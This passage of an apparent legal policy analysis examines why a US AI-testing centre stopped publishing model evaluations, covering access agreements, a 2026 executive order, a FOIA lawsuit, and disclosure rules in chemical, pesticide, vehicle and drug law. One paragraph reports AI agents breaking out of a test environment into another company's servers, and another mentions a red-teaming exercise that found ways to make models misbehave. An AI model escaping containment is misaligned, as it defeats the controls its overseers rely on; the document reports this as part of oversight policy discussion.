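The low output is unsurprising given the access agreements. The Congressional Research Service (2026) told members of Congress in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency on testing. The Center could still publish when a developer agreed, as Anthropic and OpenAI probably did for Claude and o1, but neither side had to release results.

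### Did open weights make the difference?

The Center probably published its reports on Chinese models because it needed nobody's permission. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. The testers sign no agreement, receive no confidential documents and learn nothing a rival laboratory could not find out for itself, so their scores are hardly secret under any of the statutes. DeepSeek also had no future access to withdraw from the Center.

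This explains why the Center could publish those reports, but not why it chose them. American companies also release open-weight models, and any customer can buy access to a closed model once it is on sale. The Center's September 2025 report on DeepSeek included scores for OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and for Anthropic's Opus 4. The Center may have asked the companies first, but it plainly could publish scores for named American products. It published them only for comparison, and it issued no report devoted to an American model after 2024.

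Politics probably explains some of the selection. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the Center to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish evaluations as appropriate. No similar instruction covered American models.

More than a year before the 2026 halt, NIST may have withheld test results for reasons unrelated to anyone's secrets. In August 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had finished a study near the end of the Biden administration and never published it. The study covered a two-day exercise at a conference in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024. A few dozen researchers attacked several AI products, including Meta's open-weight Llama, which is free to download, and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. Unnamed people familiar with the study told WIRED that NIST had held back several AI documents, including this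 one, for fear of clashing with the incoming administration.

The Center appears to have stopped reporting on Chinese open-weight models after June 2026, even though it still needed no permission to report on them. This suggests that permission was not the only obstacle.

### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text in the Federal Register has two provisions on secrecy, and they work differently.

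Section 3(a) sets up the classified benchmarking of cyber capabilities and the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and others from the defence department before deciding which models cross that threshold. The Center is not on the list of those consulted. NIST's director is mentioned only as the person who conveys the Commerce Department's views while the agencies design the scheme.

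Section 3(b) covers the voluntary framework for lending models to the government. Access is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". The order doesn't define these requirements and leaves them to the framework. They protect the developer as well as the state, and are the only part of the order that resembles trade secret law. The order's policy statement also includes a commitment to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", which is different from disclosure in a government press release.

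The order does not forbid the Center from publishing. Section 5 also preserves agencies' existing legal authority, so NIST formally kept its general power to share its research. The classified process covers only cyber capabilities, so if the Center found that a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, officials would need some other ground for classifying that result.

### The reported halt

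On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had separately told the Center to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The Hindustan Times republished the article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Center continued to test models and share its work inside the government.

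The same report gives reasons to think that rivalry over who controls testing played a part. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations, and some thought the order gave a new group work the Center already did. White House officials had also told the Center to take down its May announcement of new access agreements. A national-security memorandum issued the same week as the order named security officials in its passage on AI threats and left the Center out.

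This account relies entirely on unnamed sources. The White House neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. Its spokeswoman said that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" and praised Cairncross for protecting Americans while promoting innovation.

Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and the science adviser on 26 June. He supported the effort to secure critical infrastructure and the NSA's role in it, and asked them to let the Center publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the Center's reports steer American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

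The Journal reported that the halt was temporary and was meant to last while agencies carried out the order. The order's main deadlines ended on 1 August. In November, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News said the Center was still not publishing. It had lost a director within days in April and his replacement a few months later, and the head of NIST was acting director.

### A framework for the companies only

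On 3 August the White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Observers had expected to see the final version, since the order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework. An official said the White House would not "broadcast" things merely because they were unclassified.

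The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only participating companies would get the details, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the 30-day review, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them, and log who did.

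These rules are sensible protections for a developer's property, and developers would want them. The framework does not cover open models, so its nondisclosure terms cannot be the reason the Center is not reporting on DeepSeek or Kimi.

### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Of the four agencies that received Protect Democracy's requests for the framework, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied on 17 August, a date given in El-Mallawany (2026), in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*. It said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group sued on 1 September in the federal trial court in Washington, as *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, No. 26-3064. It asked the judge to order a search by 15 September and the records, or reasons for withholding them, by the end of that month. In a joint filing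 on 15 September, it narrowed its request to four categories:

- the text of the framework;
- the terms on which AI companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July under the same order;
- documents identifying the "trusted partners", the outside organisations that get a covered model early;
- records of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE.

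On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records it had found on these subjects. The Information reported the refusal directly from the letter. The details below come from a single secondary account, Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which summarises the letter and the accompanying Vaughn index, the agency's list of each withheld record and the reasons for withholding it.

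| Withheld record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies, mostly emails, naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The 30 records total 60 pages, and officials said they could not reasonably separate out any releasable passage. They cited the draft order as the record of the legal authority for both programmes. The index lists nothing described as terms for GOLD EAGLE.

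**Exemption 1** covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. The main rules are in Executive Order 13526 of 2009, and the D.C. Circuit (2025) confirmed that agencies may withhold information that meets them. Among other conditions, the information must fall into a listed category, such as scientific matters relating to national security, and the classifying official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The 30 October letter claims "grave damage".

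Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August that unclassified things need not be broadcast. Protect Democracy cited that remark and the framework's circulation among companies in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), arguing that the framework appeared to be unclassified and saying that it was not seeking classified information. The official may have been speaking loosely, or someone may have classified the framework later. The 2009 order allows classification after a FOIA request arrives, but only document by document and under a senior official's direction. A judge could ask when the framework was classified and who made the decision. Courts usually defer to a detailed sworn statement about harm to national security, but they defer less when the agency's own statements conflict.

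**Exemption 3** covers information that another statute requires an agency to withhold. The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to tell the government about cyber threats. The Act exempts from FOIA the "cyber threat indicators" (roughly, signs of an attack or a vulnerability) and "defensive measures" (roughly, ways of stopping one) that they share. A framework that officials wrote about lending models to the government does not look like either. A list of approved customers looks even less like either, unless it came with information about threats. This seems the weakest of the claims described in the account.

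**Exemption 5** covers internal government documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit. The government claims three privileges:

- The deliberative-process privilege protects advice and drafts from before a decision, so it suits the draft order.
- Attorney-client privilege protects legal advice, and the draft reportedly includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.
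- The presidential communications privilege protects exchanges involving the president and his close advisers, and it can cover final documents.

Only the last of these fits the finished framework well. Officials had also shown the framework to companies with their own interests at stake, and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that papers exchanged with such outsiders are not internal documents.

Officials cite **Exemption 4**, on confidential business information, only for the messages that name trusted partners. They say they derived the names from confidential customer lists submitted to the Cyber Director's office, and a customer list is a standard example of what companies keep private. *Bloomberg*, a case about emergency loans, supports the counter-argument that although a company supplied the list, the government decided which customers to clear. The answer may depend on whether readers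 could reconstruct a developer's customer list from the names, which they could if officials cleared most of the customers the developer proposed.

### Was the 2015 statute still in force?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act may have expired a month before the government relied on it. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the Act lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026. On 8 August the Senate passed a funding bill that would have extended it to 11 December, but the House bill had no such extension. It is unclear how Congress resolved the difference.

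A lapse would probably not decide the case, though, because the Act's expiry section preserves its protections for information that the government obtained under the Act before the end date. The framework dates from July and the last partner message from 17 September, so anything the Act covered when officials received it should have stayed covered. The main question is whether the Act ever protected records of this kind.

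The court does not appear to have ruled on the exemptions. When it does, it will consider the refusal afresh, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in another FOIA case. Even if the government loses on the 2015 Act, it could still withhold the framework under Exemption 1 alone.

### The administration's case and its critics

The administration has explained its reasons only piecemeal, citing national security, the need to coordinate agencies while they carry out the order, and the confidentiality of customer lists. A fuller case for secrecy could include three risks. Publishing the government's cyber threshold would show a foreign intelligence service which models to steal first. Developers who knew the test tasks could train their models on them, making the scores much less meaningful. A list of trusted partners would show attackers which companies already had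 a powerful model.

These are good arguments for keeping benchmarks, thresholds and perhaps partner names secret, but they don't support withholding the procedural parts of the framework, such as who decides and how a developer can object. They are also weak for Chinese open-weight models, which China's engineers can test themselves. The administration could argue at most that a report on such a model might reveal how American testers work, and the Center had accepted that risk on 1 May, when it published a report on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

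Protect Democracy bases its complaint on accountability, arguing that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen and that companies excluded by officials cannot find out why. The group also argues that "voluntary" understates the government's power. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led to a worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June.

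The complaint's best comparison is with the private sector. In July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By 26 August OpenAI had published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another independent evaluator, had published an analysis based on about 1,300 agent transcripts. Outside researchers could see what had failed, but not whether the government's own tests looked for the same failure.

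Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that closer White House control could politicise the Center's findings or lead it to tone them down in deference to industry. Others think it could bring the Center more prominence and money. The developers don't seem to have asked for the halt. OpenAI called for a stronger Center in June, and the Journal described the unit's public work as ending "despite winning praise from AI developers". A company can praise a tester and still dislike its publications, but there is no sign that a trade secret complaint caused the halt.

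### What each kind of secrecy explains

| What the public has not seen | Most likely reason | Part played by trade secret and confidentiality rules |
|---|---|---|
| Most pre-release results from 2024 to May 2026 | Access agreements, and the Center's wish to keep developers cooperative | Large |
| NIST's 2024 red-teaming study | Fear of a clash with the new administration, according to WIRED | Little or none |
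| Reports on open-weight models since June 2026 | The White House instruction | Almost none |
| Reports on closed American models since June 2026 | The same instruction | Large if the instruction ended |
| The NSA's cyber assessments | Classification | Secondary |
| The text of the framework | Claimed classification and executive privileges | None claimed |
| The names of trusted partners | Claimed classification and confidential customer lists | Shared |

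The framework's row is the clearest evidence of the administration's own position. The government did not cite Exemption 4 for that document, so it is not claiming that the rules for lending models contain any company's secrets.

In the fictional case, the White House instruction would stop the officials before they had to consider section 1905. It would also be the easiest barrier to remove, since whoever gave it could quickly withdraw it. The developer's claims would then matter again. The developer could waive those claims but not classification, and a classified score would stay classified even after the model went on sale. The more clearly the score of 4 out of 10 is the government's own work, the weaker the developer's claim under Exemption 4, but the stronger the basis for classifying the score, because officials may classify information that the government produces.

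An instruction not to publish a report does not exempt it from FOIA. If the Center has finished evaluating an open-weight model since June, a journalist could request the report, and Exemption 4 would give the agency almost no grounds to withhold it. Officials would have to show that they had properly classified the report or that it was still a draft, and either would be hard to show if it resembled the DeepSeek report the Center published in May.

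## How have other statutes opened safety data to the public?

Congress has opened several kinds of safety data that companies would rather keep private, through statutes on chemicals, pesticides, air pollution, cars and medicines. A disclosure that one of these statutes requires or permits is "authorized by law", so officials who make it do not violate section 1905. The company may still claim that the government has taken its property and must pay for it, a claim the Supreme Court addressed in a 1984 case about pesticide data.

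### Chemicals: secrecy claims that expire

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers industrial chemicals. Section 14 forbids the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to disclose information that falls within Exemption 4, but it "does not prohibit the disclosure of" health and safety studies that companies submit under the Act. Another clause bars the EPA from citing Exemption 4 when someone requests such a study under FOIA. Without that clause, the EPA could publish the studies but could also refuse requests for them.

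Under section 14, § 1905 also does not apply to anything the EPA obtains under the Act. The offence in section 14 itself applies only to someone who wilfully discloses information knowing that the section protects it, so an official who makes an honest mistake commits no crime.

The EPA may not use this exception to reveal how a company makes a chemical or the proportions of a mixture, even when that information appears in a health study. Companies can claim secrecy for other kinds of information, but Congress made this harder when it amended the Act in 2016. A company must now state that it has protected the information, that no other federal law requires its disclosure, that disclosure is likely to cause substantial competitive harm, and that rivals could not readily discover it by reverse engineering. The competitive-harm statement resembles the *National Parks* test. *Argus Leader* removed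 that test from Exemption 4 in 2019, but the decision left the Act's requirement in place because Congress had written it into a different statute.

The company must also give detailed reasons for most claims, and those claims expire after ten years unless the EPA renews them. The agency has 90 days to review a claim, but it has to review only a quarter of those that do not concern a chemical's identity. Claims for some types of information, including manufacturing processes and customers' names, need no detailed reasons and do not expire on a fixed date. The EPA must disclose any type of protected information if that is necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk, and it may not weigh the cost to the company. It normally gives the company 15 days' notice, or none if the harm is imminent and substantial.

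The record before 2016 was poor. The U.S. Code (2005) already contained the exception for health studies, but that year the Government Accountability Office reported in *Chemical Regulation* that companies claimed some information as confidential in about 95% of their notices for new chemicals. The EPA rarely challenged these claims.

Much of the dispute has been about whether chemical names can be kept secret. A study showing that an unnamed chemical damages the liver is little use to someone who works with chemicals. In 2010 the EPA announced that it would generally reject secrecy claims for chemical identities in health studies. Duvall (2018), writing for a law firm, argued that Congress wanted the public to see a chemical's effects but not a secret identity. An AI test score published without the model's name would be similarly of little use.

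Section 14 also lets companies delay disclosure more easily than the Trade Secrets Act does. If the EPA rejects a confidentiality claim, it must usually wait 30 days before disclosing the information. If the company sues within that time, the EPA generally has to wait for the court's ruling, even if the company's case is weak. Under § 1905, the fictional developer would have to persuade a judge to issue a temporary order delaying disclosure.

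### Pesticides: test results open by default

In 1947, Congress passed the main pesticide statute, the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA). It did not say whether the public could see companies' safety tests, and the Agriculture Department kept them confidential. A 1972 amendment opened the data to the public, except for trade secrets. Companies then claimed that the safety data were trade secrets, and years of litigation followed over what the exception meant.

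Congress responded in 1978 with section 10(d), which appears in the U.S. Code under *Protection of trade secrets and other information*. If a pesticide is or has ever been registered, the public may see the aims, methods and findings of "any test or experiment" on it, along with information about its effects on people, animals and the environment. The text does not distinguish between tests by who ran them, so it should cover results from a government laboratory as well as from the manufacturer. This avoids the dispute over whether an agency "obtained" its own test result from a company.

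Congress replaced the general exception for trade secrets with a short list of protected information. The EPA may not use section 10(d) to reveal manufacturing or quality-control processes, the details of methods for detecting deliberately added inert ingredients, or the identity and quantity of those ingredients. The EPA can disclose even these if it first determines that disclosure is necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk. The company then gets 30 days' notice, or as few as ten in an emergency, and can sue.

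Section 10 bars the EPA from knowingly giving a company's data to a business that makes or sells pesticides abroad, because such a business could use the data to get approval in another country without paying for its own studies. Anyone who wants to inspect the data must affirm that they are not acting for such a business, and making a false affirmation is a crime.

The list of exceptions has worked better than the 1972 wording because it leaves much less to argue about. But section 10(d) makes data available only on request, and only after a pesticide is registered. The secrecy of inert ingredients has also remained contentious, since some of them are hazardous.

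### Air pollution: one category that is never secret

Under section 114(c) of the Clean Air Act, in the U.S. Code's *Recordkeeping, inspections, monitoring, and entry*, the records that the EPA obtains from polluters "shall be available to the public". A company can withhold any part that would reveal methods or processes entitled to protection as trade secrets. But that exception excludes "emission data", so a company cannot keep its emission data secret even if they would be valuable to a rival. The U.S. Code applies the same exclusion to manufacturers of vehicles and engines.

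The Clean Air Act does not define emission data. An EPA regulation, 40 C.F.R. § 2.301, defines the term to include whatever is necessary to determine the identity, amount, frequency or concentration of an emission. This can include details of a factory's production. Suppose a plant processes 2,000 tonnes of a raw material a year and each tonne releases 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The plant emits 2,000 × 0.4 = 800 tonnes a year. The 800-tonne figure is plainly emission data. The 2,000-tonne figure is also necessary for the calculation, but competitors could use it to work out how much the plant produces.

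When the EPA began collecting greenhouse gas reports, it considered the inputs to the equations used to calculate emissions to be emission data, which it could not keep confidential. Companies objected that publishing the inputs would reveal details of their production. The agency postponed collecting the most sensitive inputs, and in 2014 it stopped requiring companies to report some of them, relying on other ways to check the results. A rule that forbids secrecy can therefore lead an agency to collect less data.

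The rule has worked well for the emissions themselves, and the EPA routinely publishes figures for named plants. In at least one state whose plan did not provide for disclosure, a federal regulation lets anyone who cannot get the data ask the EPA to obtain and publish them. The EPA then has 30 days to demand the data from the plant.

### Cars: disclosure when the Secretary thinks it necessary

The motor vehicle safety statute gives officials the most discretion. Under 49 U.S.C. § 30167, the Secretary of Transportation may disclose information of the kind 18 U.S.C. § 1905 covers in only four ways. One is to release it to the public when the Secretary "decides that disclosure is necessary" to carry out the statute's purpose of reducing traffic accidents, deaths and injuries.

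Subsection (b) requires the Secretary to disclose information about a defect if he decides it will help carry out the recall provisions. But this duty is "subject to" subsection (a), so he can disclose confidential information only in one of the four ways that subsection (a) permits. He therefore has a duty to publish a company's secret only if he has decided that publication would help and is necessary. A member of the public would struggle to force either decision.

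Officials have used this freedom cautiously. After Firestone tyres failed on Ford vehicles, Congress created an early-warning system in 2000 in which manufacturers report possible signs of defects. In 2007 the road safety agency, NHTSA, decided to treat whole classes of those reports as confidential, including warranty claims and consumer complaints made to manufacturers, but left most information on death and injury claims public. More recently it has published crash reports for automated driving systems but withheld the written accounts that companies, notably Tesla, marked as confidential.

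The public gets more safety data when a statute requires officials to publish it. Under the U.S. Code, vehicle manufacturers must send the Secretary of Transportation copies of what they tell dealers and owners about a defect, and the Secretary must post them on a public website.

### Medicines: the company has to publish

A 2007 law, U.S. Congress' *FDAAA Title VIII-Public Law 110-85*, expanded ClinicalTrials.gov, a government database of clinical trials. The resulting provisions, in 42 U.S.C. § 282(j), require the sponsor, usually a company or university, to register a covered trial and normally to submit a summary of its results within a year of completing it, without any official having to decide whether the results are secret.

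Sponsors can still withhold their manufacturing methods and redact trade secrets in the trial protocol. ClinicalTrials.gov had more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, and the reporting rules did not cover most of them. The rules exclude phase 1 drug trials, among others, which are early studies that mainly test safety.

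Compliance has been patchy. Patel (2021) wrote in *Clinical Trial Data Reporting* that sponsors reported fewer than half of results on time and never reported nearly a third. In 2026 the FDA found no results for 29.6% of the trials that very probably fell under the law. TranspariMED, which campaigns for disclosure of trial results, cites a lower estimate of 21.5% from a widely used independent tracker in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*. It attributes the difference to the law's wording, because officials have to search each trial's files to find out whether the law applies. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* mentions an analysis in which up to 59% of covered trials missed the deadline. This is compatible with the lower figures because many sponsors report late.

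The legal duty to post results seems to make a difference. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined 811 finished trials of one class of diabetes drugs. Of the 124 trials the law covered, 110 (almost 89%) had posted results, compared with 177 of the other 687 (about 26%). The paper gives 22% for the second group because it divides by all 811 trials. The comparison doesn't isolate the law's effect, because companies that sponsor large, late-stage trials may have more staff to report results whatever the law requires.

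Enforcement has been weak. The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, so a sponsor that failed to comply for a year after its deadline could owe about $3.65 million. The agency's published records show no fines so far. Its list of formal notices, *ClinicalTrials.gov*, had eight entries in July 2026, the oldest from 2021. On 30 March 2026, the agency emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. It also sent two formal notices in October, according to Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

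Officials have also read the law narrowly. The health department said sponsors did not have to report trials completed before January 2017 if the FDA approved the product only after the trial ended. Charles Seife, the science writer who later lost the Exemption 4 case over Exondys 51, challenged that reading. In 2020 a New York trial judge ruled that the 2007 law required sponsors to report those results.

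### What happened when the FDA published without a statute

The FDA's rejection letters are an example of an agency publishing first and looking for authority later. When the agency turns down a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. In July 2025 it published about 200 of these letters, and in September it released 89 more and promised to publish new ones promptly.

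In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to stop publishing drug rejection letters, calling the policy unlawful and asking that companies get notice and ten days to object (BioSpace, *FDA freezes CRL trove as ‘radical transparency’ push hits speedbump*). The agency paused publication that month, as Fierce Biotech later reported in *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. On 10 July it posted 14 more letters (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after 3-month pause*). By 12 November it appeared to have stopped again (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

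The main legal problem is that the FDA's regulations treat even the existence of an application as confidential, so publishing any letter about an undisclosed application reveals confidential information. The Center would face a similar problem with an unannounced model. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, said in BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* that publishing certain letters is "just not legal". The FDA has proposed a rule to end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential, and in April its commissioner asked Congress for explicit authority to release the letters' contents.

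### Products that are not yet on sale

The five statutes treat unreleased products differently, and here the fictional officials' problem is harder than that of most regulators.

| Statute | May the public see data on a product before it goes on sale? | Does it cover the government's own tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic Substances Control Act § 14 | Yes, for health studies on chemicals that need testing or advance notice | Unclear, since the exception is for studies "submitted" under the Act |
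| FIFRA § 10(d) | No, the EPA must have registered the pesticide | Yes, on its wording |
| Clean Air Act § 114(c) | Only as far as necessary to show whether a source complies, under the EPA's regulation | Yes, if officials take samples under the Act |
| 49 U.S.C. § 30167 | Yes, if the Secretary decides that disclosure is necessary | Probably, if officials obtain the information under the statute |
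| 42 U.S.C. § 282(j) | Often not, because sponsors can delay results for unapproved products | No, the duty concerns sponsors' trials |

The chemicals statute goes furthest. It lets the EPA release the health studies that a manufacturer submits with its required notice before making a new chemical. The EPA's regulation under the Clean Air Act generally keeps data on an unmarketed product confidential but lets the agency announce whether the product meets the limits. For medicines, a sponsor seeking a first approval can usually delay publishing its results until shortly after the decision, but by no more than two extra years. Congress and the agencies have mostly accepted that a company has a stronger claim to secrecy before launch, and have limited how long that claim lasts.

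### *Monsanto*: when publication takes property

The 1978 amendments to FIFRA, the federal pesticide law, let the EPA publish the health, safety and environmental studies that companies submitted. They also let the agency consult one company's studies when it judged a rival's application, usually in return for compensation from the rival. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million on the studies it submitted, sued. A trial judge in Missouri held the provisions unconstitutional and barred the EPA from using them, but the Supreme Court set that judgment aside in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984).

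The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Justice Blackmun, writing for the Court, first concluded that a trade secret is property to the extent that state law protects it, as Missouri's did. A company can sell a secret or put it in trust, and if the company goes bankrupt, the secret passes to the bankruptcy trustee like its other assets. But an owner who reveals the secret to people with no duty of confidence loses the property right.

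The Court then asked whether disclosure would take that property. It listed three factors from earlier cases: the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and its interference with "reasonable investment-backed expectations". For some of the data, Blackmun found the last factor so overwhelming that it settled the question. Monsanto's reasonable expectations depended on the law in force when it submitted each study, so he divided the studies by date.

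| When Monsanto submitted a study | What FIFRA said about secrecy | Would publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would not disclose trade secrets that the company had marked | Yes, if the 1972 law would have forbidden it |
| After 30 September 1978 | Safety data would be open, apart from the listed exceptions | No |

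For the earliest studies, Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act. Blackmun replied that the Act is a criminal law aimed at officials and "not a guarantee of confidentiality" to the companies that supply data. It also allows disclosures authorised by law, and a company in an industry that had long attracted public concern and regulation should have foreseen that Congress might authorise one. Justice O'Connor disagreed on this point. She thought that publishing the pre-1972 studies would also be a taking, because companies had good reason to expect secrecy.

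Between 1972 and 1978, the statute explicitly guaranteed that the EPA would not disclose studies Monsanto marked as trade secrets. Disclosing them later would destroy Monsanto's right to exclude others from the secrets, which Blackmun regarded as central to this kind of property.

After 1978 Monsanto knew the terms, so if it submitted a study in exchange for permission to sell a pesticide, it could not complain when the EPA followed them. The condition had to be rationally related to a legitimate government interest, and disclosing a pesticide's hazards easily met that standard. The Court also observed that Monsanto could forgo registration and sell a product only abroad if it valued the secret more than the American market.

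Two other parts of the decision are important for AI test results. First, Monsanto could not block disclosure by arguing that it was a taking, because a taking is lawful if the government pays. It would have to wait until disclosure caused a loss and then seek compensation, ordinarily under the Tucker Act. Second, according to a footnote, the only loss that counts toward a takings claim is the loss of an advantage over competitors. If published data reveal a product's harmful side effects and customers stop buying it, the company loses sales because the product is worth less to them, not because the government has taken a trade secret. A developer whose customers left because the Center had called its model dangerous would have no takings claim for those sales.

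### *Philip Morris*: a law that offered nothing in return

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, set a limit on this reasoning in *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly* (2002). A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to give the state a list of each brand's added ingredients in descending order of quantity. The health department could publish a list if it had a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that doing so could reduce public health risks, and the attorney general advised that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking.

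The companies had spent heavily to keep their recipes secret for decades. A three-judge panel first sided with the state, but the full court reversed and held that the law would take the companies' property without compensation.

Massachusetts compared its case to that of Monsanto's post-1978 studies, arguing that the cigarette companies knew about the law and could stop selling in the state if they disliked it. Judge Torruella's lead opinion rejected the comparison. Monsanto had received a valuable benefit in return for its data, whereas Massachusetts offered the companies only the ability to keep selling a lawful product. If that were enough, any state could take any secret by announcing its intention beforehand. He also doubted that full ingredient lists would do much for public health, which made the loss harder to justify.

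A federal law on AI testing would differ from the Massachusetts law because a score of 4 out of 10 describes a model's danger without revealing how to build it, whereas a rival could, with enough work, use an ingredient list to imitate a brand. The decision on the Massachusetts law is therefore more useful to a developer that wants to keep its documentation or full transcripts secret than to one that wants to keep a score secret.

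### Has *Horne* weakened *Monsanto*?

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a federal program to support the price of raisins, which in some years required growers to set aside part of their crop without payment. In 2002–03 the share was 47%. The Hornes refused, and the department charged them the value of the missing raisins plus a penalty of about $200,000. The government cited *Monsanto* and argued that the growers had accepted the condition by choosing to sell raisins.

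Chief Justice Roberts rejected the argument, writing that selling produce across state lines is not a special benefit that the government may make conditional on giving up a constitutional right. His reasoning undercuts any broad reading of *Monsanto* that treats every permission to sell as such a benefit, and it supports the First Circuit's view of the Massachusetts law.

But Roberts distinguished *Monsanto* rather than overruling it, noting that the earlier case was about making the sale of hazardous substances conditional on "disclosure of health, safety, and environmental information related to those hazards". The legal position of disclosure laws that resemble FIFRA is therefore much the same as before. Officials who wanted to publish the result of a test for dangerous capabilities would quote that sentence. The developer would answer that its model is ordinary software with many harmless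 uses, and that the comparison with pesticides assumes the model is hazardous, which the government has to prove.

In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken growers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter their land. It added that the government may still make a permit, licence or registration conditional on reasonable health and safety inspections, as long as the condition is connected and proportionate to the risk. That standard is stricter than the rational relation the Court accepted in *Monsanto*. The majority's emphasis on the right to exclude could also help a company argue that publishing a trade secret is always a taking, whatever the company expected, but no Supreme Court decision has gone that far for information.

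In *Valancourt Books v. Garland* (2023), the D.C. Circuit considered a federal law that required publishers to deposit copies of their books with the government, supposedly in exchange for the benefit of copyright. Because authors get copyright automatically, the publisher received nothing for its books, and the court held the demand unconstitutional. Although the case concerned physical copies, its reasoning would make it harder for the government to defend demanding an AI company's secrets while offering nothing the company did not already have.

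### Old promises and new notice

For test results, the date the developer lent the model matters more than the date the Center publishes, because the developer formed its expectations when it gave up control.

| How the Center got the information | Effect of a later law that requires publication |
|---|---|
| A developer handed over confidential documents under a CRADA, whose statute bans their disclosure | Probably a taking, as for Monsanto's studies of 1972 to 1978 |
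| A developer lent a model under an agreement that promised to keep the results secret | Possibly a taking, if the result is the developer's property |
| A developer lent a model under an agreement that did not mention results | Probably not a taking, although Justice O'Connor's view would favour the developer |
| A developer lent a model after the law had announced what officials would publish | Probably not a taking, if the law concerns the danger and the exchange is a real one |
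| The Center bought access to the public version or downloaded open weights | No taking unless the result reveals a secret that the Center got some other way |

The second row is the least certain. In *Monsanto* the promise came from Congress, whereas in an access agreement it comes from an agency, and the parties may not have meant the document to be binding. But Blackmun also wrote more generally of an "express promise", and a signed secrecy clause is one. A takings claim also requires that the developer owned the information, and a score that federal testers produced with their own task may never have been its property.

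The third row depends on how a judge sees the AI industry. Blackmun thought that pesticide makers should have expected disclosure because the government had regulated them for decades. A developer that lent a model in 2024 could argue that no comparable regulation of AI existed. But governments had been publicly discussing the dangers of these models for at least a year, and the developer lent the model for safety testing.

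Suppose a law requiring publication takes effect on 1 March 2027. The fictional developer lent its model before December 2026, so the score of 4 out of 10 is old data even if the Center publishes it in April. If the agreement promised to keep results secret, the government might owe compensation. The amount would probably be small, because the model would have been on sale since 15 December and rivals would know roughly what the public version could do. Compensation would be higher for publishing full transcripts from the version without safeguards, and higher still for publishing the developer's documentation.

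The Center could not avoid the old promise by repeating the test on the copy it already had, because the developer supplied that copy on the old terms, which would also cover a new report. The Center could instead ask the developer to lend the model again under the new law, or test the version that any customer can buy.

The government's position is strongest when access is voluntary and the law gives clear notice, because a developer that dislikes the terms can keep its secret and still sell its model. A developer that refuses access has little basis for a takings claim, but the Center may then have no model to test. Compulsory access would solve that problem but make the takings question harder, because under *Horne* and *Philip Morris* the developer could ask what it had received in return.

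## What would a statute on AI test results have to say?

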